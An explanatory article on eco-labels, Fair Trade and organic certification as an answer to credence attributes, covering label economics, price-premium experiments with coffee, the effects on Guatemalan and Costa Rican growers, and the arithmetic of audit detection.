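# Eco-labels, fair-trade and organic certification: labels for attributes buyers cannot verify

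## Attributes buyers can never check, and what a label adds

A certification label shows that someone other than the seller has checked how the producer made a product. Familiar examples are organic seals, the Fairtrade mark and the eco-labels on timber and fish. They cover facts that a buyer may care a lot about but cannot discover by looking at or using the product, such as whether a farmer sprayed the crop or whether dolphins drowned in the net. Economists call these credence attributes because the buyer has to take them on trust. Most of the standard examples come from food, but the category is wider. The alignment of an AI system, roughly the degree to which its goals are those its developers and users intend, may also belong to it.

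A shopper can read the price, weight and roasting date on a packet of ground coffee before buying it. Attributes like these, which a buyer can judge before purchase, are search attributes. To judge the taste she has to brew a cup, and she needs a few weeks to find out how well the coffee keeps. These are experience attributes, which a buyer learns by using the product, and if the coffee turns out stale she buys another brand next time. Suppose the packet is also labelled "shade-grown, no synthetic pesticides, fair pay for pickers". She can drink the coffee every morning for a year without learning whether any of these claims is true.

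The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities. Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2023), in *Contesting Fake News*, quote Darby and Karni's definition: "Credence qualities are those which, although worthwhile, cannot be evaluated in normal use." To assess them, a buyer needs further information, which costs money. This definition is more careful than the usual paraphrase, "attributes nobody can verify", because it does not require that checking be impossible. Darby and Karni also wrote of qualities rather than goods, so one packet of coffee can have all three kinds.

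### The surgeon and the coffee packet

Darby and Karni's own example was the removal of an appendix. The operation helps only if the organ was diseased, and a patient who feels fine afterwards cannot tell whether it was. Unlike the patient, who does not know what he needs, a coffee drinker knows what she wants but cannot see whether she got it.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace two lines of research to the 1973 paper. One concerns experts, such as doctors and mechanics, who diagnose a problem and then sell the remedy. Their customers can tell whether the remedy worked, but not whether they needed it. The other concerns goods that differ only in how they are produced: organic food, tuna from dolphin-friendly boats, electricity from low-emission plants. This research usually assumes that buyers know what they want but can't observe what they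 get or how it benefits them. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey of experiments, treat the two literatures as more or less disconnected, so a result from one does not automatically hold in the other.

The expert has more ways to cheat. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a mechanic can replace an engine that only needed adjusting (overtreatment), do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), or do the small job and bill for the large one (overcharging). *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) emphasizes that such fraud stems from selling diagnosis and repair together. It is cheaper for one garage to do both than for two to split the work, so the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also profits from the repair.

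The temptation shows up in the field. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite another Swiss study, which found the average person a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. (That fits overtreatment, although doctors' families may also just be healthier.)

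When buyers cannot tell how a product was made, overcharging is the fraud that matters. Someone who pays the organic price for ordinary coffee is like a motorist who pays for a filter change that the mechanic never made.

The division is not so clear, because coffee buyers may need a diagnosis too. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, complains that agricultural economists assume they don't. These economists study what he calls the treatment stage, meaning whether the buyer gets what the label describes, and take for granted that she was right to want it. But somebody told her that shade trees, salt or dolphins mattered, perhaps a firm, a campaign group or a regulator, and any of these can be mistaken or have something to sell.

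Sheldon uses tuna as an example of a correct diagnosis. The fleets were killing too many dolphins, and changed fishing methods plus a label were a fitting treatment. The Starbucks case is less settled. The company already had a reputation for social responsibility in the 1990s, and in 2000 the campaign group Global Exchange threatened it with a boycott unless it sold and promoted fair-trade coffee. Both sides were acting as experts on the buyer's behalf, and the contest between them determined what counted as responsible coffee. Sheldon's example of a diagnosis that may have been wrong is the expert report behind the 2015 US dietary guidelines. A critic accused its committee of neglecting evidence on saturated fat and low-carbohydrate diets, and some members had potential conflicts of interest.

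His complaint applies particularly to organic food. *A Review of Eco-labels and their Economic Impact* (Yokessa and Marette, 2019) reports that beliefs about safety, health and the environment are among the main reasons people buy it, but that there is little scientific evidence that eating it is healthier. Even a perfect audit establishes only that the food is organic, and certifiers are not hired to assess whether buyers have a good reason to want it.

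### Why honest producers disappear

Even when buyers are right about what they want and diagnosis is not an issue, the market can still fail them, as an example with invented numbers shows. A packet of green coffee, grown in a way that buyers like but cannot observe, costs 12 to produce and is worth 15 to them. A packet of plain coffee costs 10 and is worth 10. Each green packet therefore creates 3 of value, and each plain packet creates none. The example assumes that buyers pay whatever they expect a packet to be worth, and that they know what share of "green" claims are true but not which ones.

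If half the claims are true, a packet with the claim on it is worth 12.5 on average, so it sells for that price. The green producer earns 0.5, while a producer who prints the same claim on a packet of plain coffee earns 2.5. Some green producers switch to plain coffee, the share of true claims falls, and buyers, who know this, pay less.

| Share of "green" claims that are true | Price | Green producer's profit | False claimant's profit |
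|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| 0% | 10 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, a seller who lies earns 2 more per packet than an honest one, since both get the same price and only the honest seller bears the cost of the green practice. Even when every claim is true, the first producer to cheat raises its profit from 3 to 5 per packet, so nothing stops the share of true claims from falling. Once that share drops below 40%, green producers lose money and leave, and the price ends at 10. Buyers would still pay 15 for a genuinely green packet, and producers would still supply it for 12.

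The reasoning comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which applied it to used cars. In the example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three-quarters of p, so they refuse to pay p. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade that never happens as well as what cheated customers lose.

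The buyer of a used car will know within a few months whether it is defective, so sellers can build reputations and customers can avoid the bad ones. This mechanism barely works for credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after purchase, such as whether coffee was grown organically. *On the Economics of Labels* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2014) explains that a brand name lets customers punish a firm that delivers less than it promised, but only if they find out. A brand owner that vouches for a credence attribute is certifying itself, which is why firms with well-known brands still go to outside certifiers.

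Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested reputation in a laboratory credence market for expert services, with 936 participants. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to efficiency. Competition lowered prices, but it did not raise efficiency unless sellers were also liable for insufficient treatment. Because these customers could tell when a treatment had failed, and coffee drinkers get no such signal, reputation had, if anything, a better chance of working in the experiment than it does in the coffee market.

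A label that costs 1 per packet, and that only green producers can get, makes green production profitable again. A labelled packet sells for 15 and costs 13, so its producer earns 2, while a plain producer sells at 10 and earns nothing. Green production stays profitable at any label cost below 3. Checking uses up 1 of the 3 units of value, which is a loss compared with a world where sellers told the truth, but the result is still far better than the bottom row of the table. It depends on the label keeping cheats out, however. Real audits miss things, and a cheat with a good chance of passing has the same incentive as before.

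A reliable label does not necessarily benefit everyone. Sheldon describes a model, built with Brian Roe, in which firms must pay a sunk cost to enter the market. Without a label, only one firm survives, and it sells the low-quality good at a monopoly price. With a label, a second firm can enter with a better product, and competition lowers prices. Bonroy and Constantatos object that this result depends on the entry cost. If entry is free, two firms can survive without a label, and they sell at cost because buyers cannot tell their goods apart. Once a label lets buyers distinguish the goods, the firms compete less on price. Poorer buyers then pay more for the worse good and lose the even chance they had of getting the better one cheaply. This harm arises only if the better good stays on sale when nobody can recognise it. Where the practice is expensive, as in the table, the better good disappears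 without a label, so poorer buyers had no chance of getting it cheaply before the label.

### From the farm to the mark on the shelf

A label gives the shopper a mark she can check before she pays. In that sense, certification turns a credence attribute into a search attribute. This slightly overstates the change, because she must still trust that the mark accurately describes the farm. But she is now trusting a group of organisations that ideally have less to gain from lying than the company selling the coffee.

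Most of these marks are pass or fail. Bonroy and Constantatos note that certifying the exact level of an attribute in every product would be expensive and that shoppers would struggle to interpret the result. A certifying body therefore usually sets a threshold and checks whether the product meets it. A farm that barely meets the threshold can carry the same mark as one that far exceeds it, so the mark itself doesn't reward the second farm for doing more.

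The system behind the mark has several parts, and a sack of coffee passes through all of them.

The standard setter writes the requirements and usually owns the label. Governments do this for organic food in the United States and the European Union. Elsewhere, standard setters are mostly private bodies and non-profits. Yokessa and Marette put the publicly owned share of eco-labels in 2012 at one-sixth. The standard setter has to turn a general aim into requirements that an inspector can check. For example, it might define "shade-grown" by a minimum canopy cover and a minimum number of tree species.

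The certifier's auditor visits the farm, reads the spraying records, walks the plots, talks to pickers, and reports whether the farm meets the standard. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for a limited period. If the coffee comes from a cooperative of several hundred smallholders, the auditor generally inspects the cooperative's internal checks and then visits a sample of the farms.

Accreditation bodies check that certifiers have competent staff, follow the procedures and avoid conflicts of interest, and they can suspend those that fail. The US Department of Agriculture accredits the certifiers of American organic food. The company Assurance Services International accredits certifiers of forests and fisheries under the two best-known schemes.

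None of this would help if someone swapped the coffee on the way to the shop. Certified beans look like any other beans, so the exporter, the roaster and the packer all have to keep chain-of-custody records, which track the certified goods from producer to shop. Part of the check is arithmetic. Beans lose about a sixth of their weight in roasting, so a roaster who bought ten tonnes of certified beans and sold ten tonnes of certified coffee would have to explain the discrepancy. Many schemes require certified goods to stay physically separate. Others allow mixing as long as the certified volume sold does not exceed the certified volume bought. Fairtrade permits this "mass balance" for cocoa and sugar, among other things, so a chocolate bar with the mark may contain none of the beans that farmers sold on Fairtrade terms, although the farmers still received the money.

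The last part is the licence to use the mark. The label is normally a trademark, and a company that wants to use it signs a contract, accepts rules about how to display it and often pays a fee. The owner can withdraw the licence, or sue a company that prints the mark without one. Legislation, rather than a trademark licence, controls the use of the word "organic". A self-declared label, which a seller awards to its own product with no outside check, has none of these parts, though it can look much the same on the shelf.

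### What the main labels certify

Organic labels certify a method of farming, not taste or nutrition. The farmer avoids most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers and all genetically modified seed, and animals get organic feed and access to the outdoors. Coffee land must normally be farmed under these rules for three years before its crop can carry the label.

Fairtrade certifies terms of trade and some conditions on the farm. For coffee and most other major products, the buyer pays producers at least a minimum price, even when the market price is lower, plus an additional sum, which the cooperative's members decide how to spend. The standards also forbid forced and child labour and restrict certain pesticides.

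The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies how owners manage forests. Its standards cover legal compliance, the rights of workers and Indigenous peoples, and the protection of areas with high conservation value, and they restrict the conversion of natural forest to other uses. On paper and furniture, "FSC 100%" means that all the wood came from certified forests, while "FSC Mix" also allows recycled material and uncertified wood that has passed a lighter check.

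The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certifies wild-capture fisheries and leaves fish farms to other schemes. Auditors assess whether the fish stock is healthy, how fishing affects the ecosystem, and whether managers can respond when conditions change. A fishery can pass on condition that it makes improvements by a deadline, so a certified fishery may still have problems to fix.

Dolphin-safe labels on tuna have the narrowest scope. Under US rules, the crew must not have intentionally set nets around dolphins to catch the tuna swimming beneath them, and no dolphin may have died or been seriously injured in the net sets that caught the tuna. The label does not cover the state of the tuna stock or the sharks and turtles that die in the nets. Yokessa and Marette credit the label's wide adoption in the 1990s with an impressive fall in the number of dolphins killed.

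### Cases at the edge of the definition

Pesticide residues on coffee fit Darby and Karni's definition of a credence quality, even though a laboratory can measure them down to a few parts per billion. The shopper cannot judge residues in normal use, and the test would cost far more than the coffee. Sheldon notes that Julie Caswell and Eliza Mojduszka, the economists who brought credence goods into the study of food, had similar cases in mind, such as protein content and contamination with *E. coli*.

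Unlike shade trees, pesticide residue is in the bean itself, so a rival firm, a consumer magazine or a regulator can test a packet from the shelf without the farm's permission. Low pay, by contrast, leaves no chemical trace in the coffee. A residue test still cannot replace an organic audit, because a sprayed crop may be clean by harvest and an organic one may carry spray that drifted from a neighbour's field.

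Whether something is a credence attribute depends partly on the buyer. Someone who buys free-range eggs at the farm gate can see the hens, but a supermarket shopper cannot tell from the egg how the hen was kept. Similarly, a surgeon who needs her appendix removed can judge her treatment better than most patients can. Even the farm-gate customer would struggle to confirm that the eggs meet EU rules, which require four square metres of outdoor space per hen and access through the day. She would have to count the birds, measure the field and come back on other days, including wet ones. The EU instead has the producer's category stamped on the shell, with 1 for free range and 3 for cages. This is about the simplest way to turn a credence attribute into a search attribute.

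A scandal can reveal an attribute that buyers cannot check themselves. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland reported horse DNA in burgers that supermarkets had been selling as beef. People who had eaten the burgers without noticing anything learned of it only because an outside body paid for tests. The species of the meat is still not an experience attribute, because nobody learned it by eating. The tests covered particular batches, so buyers still could not tell what meat was in the next burger.

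The threat of exposure can still deter false claims. Sheldon describes a model by Timothy Feddersen and Thomas Gilligan in which an activist group inspects one of two firms at random and tells consumers what it finds. That can be enough to keep at least one firm supplying the better good, even though consumers never observe the quality themselves. The smaller the chance of exposure, the larger the penalty must be. In the coffee example, a false claimant gains 2 per packet over an honest green producer. If the chance of exposure is one in twenty, fines and lost sales together must exceed 40 for every packet sold, which is four times what the packet cost to make.

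## The price premium: who pays it and who receives it

In the invented coffee example, buyers paid 15 for a packet they believed to be green and 10 for a plain one. Real labels also need a price premium to cover the costlier practice, the audit and any extra income for the farmer. Estimates of what buyers pay vary widely, partly because researchers use "premium" for three different quantities.

Stated willingness to pay is what people tell an interviewer they would pay. The observed premium is the difference between the shop prices of labelled and unlabelled goods. The causal effect of a label is the change in price or sales from adding the label while everything else stays the same.

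The observed premium can overstate a label's effect, since a labelled coffee may cost more because its beans are better. It can also understate the effect if sellers don't charge extra for the label. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, cite Reinstein and Song's finding that most of the largest American coffee retailers charged the same for Fair Trade coffee as for comparable coffee. The observed premium there was zero, whether or not the label attracted customers. In British supermarkets, Galarraga and Markandya found that coffee with a "green" label sold for about 11% more. They grouped Fair Trade, organic and shade-grown coffee together, and the sellers had chosen which coffees to stock and what to charge, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the premium was due to any one label.

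### What people tell interviewers

Surveys give the highest estimates of the premium buyers will pay. When Hertel, Scruggs and Heidkamp surveyed American coffee buyers in 2006, over 75% said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound, about 16% of the average price at the time, for Fair Trade coffee. More than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. In a 1999 poll by the Program on International Policy Attitudes, 76% said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. Respondents don't have to spend any money when they answer, and saying no can feel like admitting to meanness.

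*Understanding the Impact of Consumer-Oriented Assurance Schemes* (Deconinck and Hobeika, 2023), a review for the OECD, cites a comparison of studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they paid. In the median study, the stated amount was 35% higher than the amount paid. At that rate, people who said they would pay a premium of 50 cents would actually pay about 37 cents, which is still a respectable premium.

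Market shares suggest a wider gap. Organic is by far the most widely used of the voluntary standards in the review, yet organic food rarely exceeded 10% of a country's retail food sales in 2020. In the United States, 77% of consumers said that sustainability mattered when they chose products, but products marketed as sustainable made up 17% of packaged-goods sales in 2021. Shares are a rough test, though, because a shopper who would pay 10% more for organic milk won't buy it if it costs 40% more or if her shop doesn't stock it.

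Some surveys find less willingness to pay a premium. In 2022, the OECD and the research network EIT Food asked 1,000 Canadians to rate statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Respondents gave an average of 5.0 to the idea that people have a moral obligation to use environmentally friendly products, but 3.6, below the midpoint, to "I am willing to pay more for food products with a sustainability label." They rated taste, health and a low price as more important than a label.

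### Two coffees in 26 shops

Measuring the causal effect of a label requires putting it on some products and withholding it from others at random. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira did this in 2008 and 2009 in 26 shops of an American grocery chain in Connecticut, Massachusetts, Maine and Rhode Island. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which customers scooped from bulk bins. The chain had been selling both at the same prices as similar uncertified coffees.

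In the first experiment, the bins carried a two-inch Fair Trade label for four weeks and a placebo label for another four. The placebo had the same size and colours but showed only the supplier's brand name, which was already on the bin. Almost any new sticker may attract attention, and without the placebo the researchers could not have separated that effect from the effect of the Fair Trade claim. They matched the shops in pairs by sales and location and randomly chose which shop in each pair started with which label. They also removed every other mention of Fair Trade from the bulk coffee section.

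At equal prices, the Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by almost 10%. The estimate was 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast, though the French roast result was somewhat more likely to be due to chance. Part of the gain replaced sales of a darker French roast without the label, which fell by about 9%.

The second experiment raised the price of both coffees by a dollar in half of the shops at a time. All the bins now had a Fair Trade label, and the labels on the coffees with raised prices said that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast held steady after its price rose 8%, with an estimated increase of 2%. The blend's price rose 9% and its sales fell 30%, with many buyers apparently switching to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

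At a 9% higher price, the shop sold 30% less of the blend, so its revenue from the blend fell by about 24% (1.09 × 0.70 ≈ 0.76). Revenue from the French roast rose by about 10%, but this estimate is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the effect on quantity runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%, and at the lower end revenue from that coffee would have fallen too.

Hainmueller and colleagues conclude that customers for the more expensive French roast would pay an 8% premium for Fair Trade and customers for the cheaper blend would not. They support this with the chain's older sales records, which show that without a message about Fair Trade, a 1% price change moved sales of any of these coffees by about 4% in the opposite direction. An 8% increase would therefore normally have reduced French roast sales by about a third, while sales of the blend responded much as they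 had in the past. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the older records cover week-long price cuts, when some customers stock up, and a price rise need not have the same effect in reverse.

The same records give a rough estimate of the label's value to the average customer. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 4%, a label that raises sales by 10% has the same effect as a 2.5% price cut, or just under 30 cents a pound. The people in the 2006 survey said they would pay much more. If half of them would pay an extra dollar, another quarter 50 cents and the rest nothing, the average is over 60 cents, and they were thinking of coffee that cost about $3 a pound rather than $11 or $12.

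These shoppers were also unusual. The chain was relatively expensive and known for supporting organic farming and social causes. When the researchers showed the label to about 450 of its customers, 90% could say what it meant, whereas a market research firm had found in 2007 that only 23% of American consumers recognised it. On the other hand, the experiments took place in a severe recession, which probably made people less willing to pay more.

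### Coffee auctions, towels and tinned tuna

Online auctions let buyers set the price. For another paper titled *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin sold coffee on eBay between March 2007 and August 2009 under an invented brand, Cambridge Beans. They ran 130 pairs of auctions, each for three one-pound bags. In every pair, one lot carried the Fair Trade logo and a line of explanation, and the other carried a logo with the words "Premium Coffee". Both auctions opened and closed at the same time, and their order in the listings was randomized.

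The Fair Trade lot fetched 23% more on average, but that figure is the mean of 130 percentages, and a small difference between two low bids makes a large percentage. The average winning bids were $9.60 for the Fair Trade lot and $8.28 for the other, a difference of 16%. With shipping, which added more than $8, the difference was 8%. The $1.32 difference for three bags is 44 cents a pound, not far from the 30 cents that the shop experiment implies.

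Auction prices mainly reflect what the keenest bidders will pay, because the runner-up's bid largely determines the winner's price. The typical auction had four bidders, and 142 people won all 260 lots. The Fair Trade lots also had "Fair Trade" in their titles, so anyone searching eBay for Fair Trade coffee would have found them more easily. The auctions are still useful evidence of how the premium fared in the recession. It averaged 22% up to August 2008 and 25% in 2009. But the share of pairs in which the Fair Trade lot sold for more fell from 67% to 48%, so a few large differences kept the average high.

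The New York furnishings store ABC Carpet and Home made its own label for a test in 2005. Its "Fair and Square" signs said that the towels or candles came from workplaces with fair and safe conditions. Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, compared one labelled and one unlabelled brand of each product. The signs alone raised sales of the labelled brands by about 10%, a result that could easily be due to chance. With the signs up and prices 10% to 20% higher, sales rose by 16% to 33%.

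A higher price would not normally make people buy more of something. Hiscox and Smyth suggest that it made the label more believable, or that shoppers took it as a sign of quality. They couldn't tell which, because the store did not let them raise the price of an unlabelled brand. The results also call for caution because sales were measured in dollars. When prices rose by 20% and candle sales by 26%, the number of candles sold rose by only about 5%. Weekly sales of the labelled towels were lower in all three labelled phases than before the test. Their market share rose because sales of the rival brand fell by almost two-thirds, and the estimated gain depends on how well the statistical model corrects for season and trend. The test also had no placebo sign.

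The best-known market-wide evidence concerns canned tuna. Teisl, Roe and Hicks used supermarket scanner data to track its sales before and after dolphin-safe labels appeared in April 1990. Hainmueller and colleagues report that tuna's market share, measured against other canned seafood and meat, rose substantially. Unlike the other studies, this one covers ordinary shoppers across the United States, but it has no randomly chosen control group. The measured response to the label therefore also includes the effects of decisions canners and shops made about prices and distribution over the same period.

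All of this evidence predates the food price inflation of the early 2020s. The eBay auctions show that some buyers kept paying for Fair Trade when jobs were scarce. Inflation strains households differently because it also raises the price of unlabelled products, and a household that was comfortable with the premium may start economising on all its food shopping.

### How free entry eats up the premium

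Fair Trade rules apply to the price of unroasted beans, so farmers may receive only a small part of the extra dollar a shopper pays for a pound of Fair Trade coffee. At the time of the shop experiment, the minimum price was about $1.25 a pound, and importers paid a "social premium" of 10 cents on top. Beans lose weight in roasting, so a pound of coffee in the shop takes 1.2 pounds of unroasted beans. The market price was above the minimum, so the farmers' cooperative was entitled to about 12 cents extra for each pound sold in the shop.

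Even this may not leave growers better off. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that Fair Trade's rules allow competition among growers to destroy the benefit, even if nobody cheats. Any cooperative of small farmers that meets the standard can get a certificate, and nobody limits how much coffee the certifiers approve. A certificate lets the cooperative sell its coffee as Fair Trade but does not guarantee a buyer. The cooperative sells the rest on the ordinary market at the ordinary price, although it has paid to certify that coffee too.

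The benefit of certification per pound of certified coffee is

B = s × (ρ + max(0, f − p)) − c

where *s* is the share of certified coffee that the cooperative manages to sell as Fair Trade, ρ is the social premium, *f* is the floor price, *p* is the market price and *c* is the cost of certification. The expression in brackets is the extra price for a pound that does sell as Fair Trade. As long as growers expect B to be positive, more of them join. The number of Fair Trade buyers hasn't changed, so each cooperative sells a smaller share of its coffee on Fair Trade terms, and *s* falls until the expected benefit is zero.

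With a floor of 121 cents, a social premium of 10 cents and a certification cost of 3 cents a pound, the break-even shares look like this:

| Market price (cents per pound) | Extra price for coffee sold as Fair Trade | Share sold as Fair Trade at which certification breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 121 or more | 10 | 30% |
| 101 | 30 | 10% |
| 61 | 70 | about 4% |

Raising the Fair Trade minimum price would not help growers for long, because a higher premium attracts more growers, and each then sells a smaller share of their coffee on Fair Trade terms. By one estimate, the small producers who could meet the requirements grow about seven times as much coffee as the Fair Trade market buys. Certifiers also have no reason to limit the number of growers, since they earn a fee for every certificate.

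To test the argument, de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet used a large Guatemalan cooperative association's records of 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 export sales from 1997 to 2009. All of the association's coffee was certified. Better beans fetch more with or without a label, so a simple price comparison could mislead. But the association often sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part as ordinary coffee in the same month, and those prices differ only because of the terms of sale.

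The importers kept to the rules. In the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, when the world price fell to about 61 cents, Fair Trade coffee sold for about 60 cents more. But the association could sell little of its coffee as Fair Trade. The Fair Trade share never rose above 28% in any year, and it was down to 13% at the worst of the crisis, when the higher price would have mattered most. If the association had been free to choose, it would have sold more as Fair Trade when the premium was high. De Janvry and colleagues take the fall as a sign that too many certified growers were competing for the same buyers.

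The 60 cents came to about 10 cents when averaged over all the certified coffee. The average for the 13 years was 4.4 cents a pound. Certification was free until 2004 and cost about 3 cents a pound afterwards, so the net benefit was 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, with a net loss of 1.2 cents from 2005 to 2009. For the median grower, 2.5 cents a pound comes to about $53 a year, or 1.5% of household consumption. The gain is closer to $20 if the cooperative and the mill keep their usual share of the price.

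The floor is also supposed to protect growers against market swings, but it did even worse at this, giving them almost no protection. If the association had sold everything on Fair Trade terms, the standard deviation of its price would have fallen from 32.4 cents to 14.3, but it actually fell only to 32.0.

These results don't fit the theory perfectly. If entry had pushed the benefit to zero in every year, the share sold in the crisis would have been even lower. Growers decide in advance whether to certify, based on what they expect, so they can gain in a crisis and lose in ordinary years. The loss in the later years also depends on the estimate of certification costs. The association's certified coffee earned an extra 1.8 cents a pound in those years, so its growers would have come out slightly ahead if certification cost less than that.

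Deconinck and Hobeika report that, across several standards, certified farmers sell between 30% and 70% of their output without the label. They point out that once a farmers' organisation has the staff and records for one certificate, adding members is cheap and leaving some neighbours out is awkward. If this is also why so much certified coffee is sold without the label, much of the surplus costs very little and wastes little of the premium. This explanation would not account for why the share sold as Fair Trade fell when the premium rose.

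### Who gained in Costa Rica

*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) traces the money further, to the households that grow, pick and transport the coffee. It uses records of all 329 coffee mills that operated in Costa Rica between 1999 and 2014. Farmers there deliver their harvest to a mill, which often belongs to their cooperative, and the mill processes and sells the beans.

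Certified and uncertified mills may differ in many ways. Managers of certified cooperatives told Dragusanu and colleagues that producers turned to Fair Trade when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise, so a simple comparison with uncertified mills might make certification look worse than it is. The researchers instead compared each mill with itself over time. They found that certified mills got higher prices and earned more revenue in years when the floor price was above the market price. Certification also made a mill less likely to close.

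The mills' records don't distinguish Fair Trade sales from other sales, so the researchers inferred the share from prices. When the gap between the Fair Trade price and the market price widened by 1 cent, the average price that certified mills received rose by 0.11 cents. If the mills had sold all their coffee as Fair Trade, the average price would have risen by the full cent. If this estimate is accurate, about 11% of the eligible coffee was sold as Fair Trade, half the share in Guatemala.

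To examine incomes, the study used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 and compared districts by how much of their coffee exports came from certified mills. The figures below compare a district with no certified exports to one with the average amount.

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in average income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | +2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | no detectable effect |
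| Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell | 6% | −2.6% |

About a tenth of the farm owners' gain came at the expense of intermediaries, whose work the cooperatives had partly taken over. Intermediaries had earned about 40% more than farm owners, so this reduced inequality between the two groups. The study detected no gain for the pickers, who are the poorest and by far the most numerous. Cooperatives often spend the social premium on schools and scholarships, but school enrolment did not rise, and high-school enrolment among intermediaries' children fell by 7.3 percentage points.

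The 2.2% gain in Costa Rica and the near-zero benefit in Guatemala are closer than they look. In both studies, growers sold only a small part of their certified coffee as Fair Trade and gained mainly when the floor was above the market price. The Costa Rican household data begin in 2001, in the middle of the coffee crisis, when the Guatemalan growers were also benefiting from certification. The Guatemalan losses came later, after the market had recovered and the fees had started. The Costa Rican estimate also covers all farm owners in a district, including those who sold to uncertified mills, so owners who belonged to a certified cooperative may have gained more than 2.2%. Neither study measures slower benefits such as access to credit or lasting ties with a buyer.

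The floor has mattered less recently. Fairtrade raised it to $1.80 a pound in August 2023, but in February 2025 the market price went above $4. At that level, a cooperative gets only the social premium, now 20 cents, on top of the market price for coffee it manages to sell as Fair Trade. Fair Trade then adds about 5% to the market price, compared with almost 100% during the crisis.

Evidence on other certification schemes is mixed. Deconinck and Hobeika cite a review by Traldi of 45 studies with credible research designs. About half of the results on economic outcomes were positive, 38% showed no clear difference and 12% were negative. Three-quarters of this literature is about coffee, so it provides little evidence on cotton or soybeans, although large areas of both are certified.

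An organic label can succeed even if the farmer's net benefit is zero. Organic yields are generally about 20% lower than conventional ones, so if a hectare costs the same to farm either way, each organic kilo costs 25% more to grow. The premium is enough if it covers that difference, and buyers get the farming method they wanted if the audit is sound. Fair Trade also sets conditions for the farm, but its main promise is to make growers better off, and free entry erodes that gain.

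### Paying for a belief

The premium depends on what buyers believe about a product, as the eBay auctions clearly show. All the coffee in them was Fair Trade certified, including the bags marked "Premium Coffee". The bidders who paid an average of 44 cents a pound more got the same beans from the same roaster, and the farmers had received no more for one bag than for the other. In the New York store, the makers of the unlabelled towels and candles had given the same written assurances about working conditions as the makers of the labelled ones. The store's sign still appears to have attracted customers, even though no outside inspector had visited any of the factories for the test.

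A premium is good evidence that some buyers will spend more to support fair pay or organic farming, or at least to feel that they have. But they would pay the same for a false label that they believed, so the size of a premium is no evidence that the label is true. The lack of a premium isn't evidence against a label either, since the 26 shops charged nothing extra before the experiment for coffee that really was certified.

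A large premium also makes cheating more profitable. During the coffee crisis, anyone who could pass off ordinary beans as Fair Trade would have nearly doubled their price. De Janvry and colleagues found little sign of improper certification, and their records show that importers paid what the rules required. The records contain prices, quantities and grades of beans, so an auditor has to go and check whether a cooperative let its members vote on how to spend the social premium, or whether a farm kept to the pesticide rules.

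## What an audit can detect, and who pays the auditor

A certificate can mislead a buyer in two ways. The producer may break the rules without the certifier noticing, for instance by spraying an organic field with a banned pesticide and leaving the receipt out of the records. Or the producer may follow every rule without achieving what buyers hoped for. A timber company can meet its standard even if the forest would have looked the same without certification. Better audits can reduce undetected cheating, but they can't help when following the rules doesn't produce the result buyers want.

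### When cheating pays

A producer who cares only about money will cheat if

G > p × L

where *G* is a year's gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of getting caught that year and *L* is the loss if that happens. Suppose a farm can gain 100,000 a year by selling ordinary grain as organic, and the chance of getting caught is 5%. Cheating then pays unless the loss is above 2 million.

Certifiers cannot threaten anything like that. A farm whose US organic certificate is revoked cannot get another for five years. If honest organic farming would have earned it an extra 20,000 a year, losing the certificate costs 100,000, which is only one year's gain from cheating. A larger penalty has to come from a court, and a fine can't take more than the farmer owns. If the farmer owns 500,000, the chance of detection has to be above 20% to deter cheating. Prison adds to the loss, but The Counter's *In the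 largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) describes prosecutions for organic fraud as fairly uncommon.

A violation has consequences only if the auditor looks in the right place, recognises the violation and reports it, and someone then acts on the report. If each of these four steps has an even chance of happening, only about 6% of violations have consequences. More inspections won't help much if auditors don't report what they find.

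### How many certificates are true

Suppose 1,000 producers apply for a label and 600 of them follow the rules. Auditors pass 98% of those 600. The table compares auditors who also pass 30% of the 400 rule-breakers with auditors who pass only 5% of them.

| | 30% of rule-breakers pass | 5% of rule-breakers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for producers who comply | 588 | 588 |
| Certificates for rule-breakers | 120 | 20 |
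| Share of certificates that are true | 83% | 97% |

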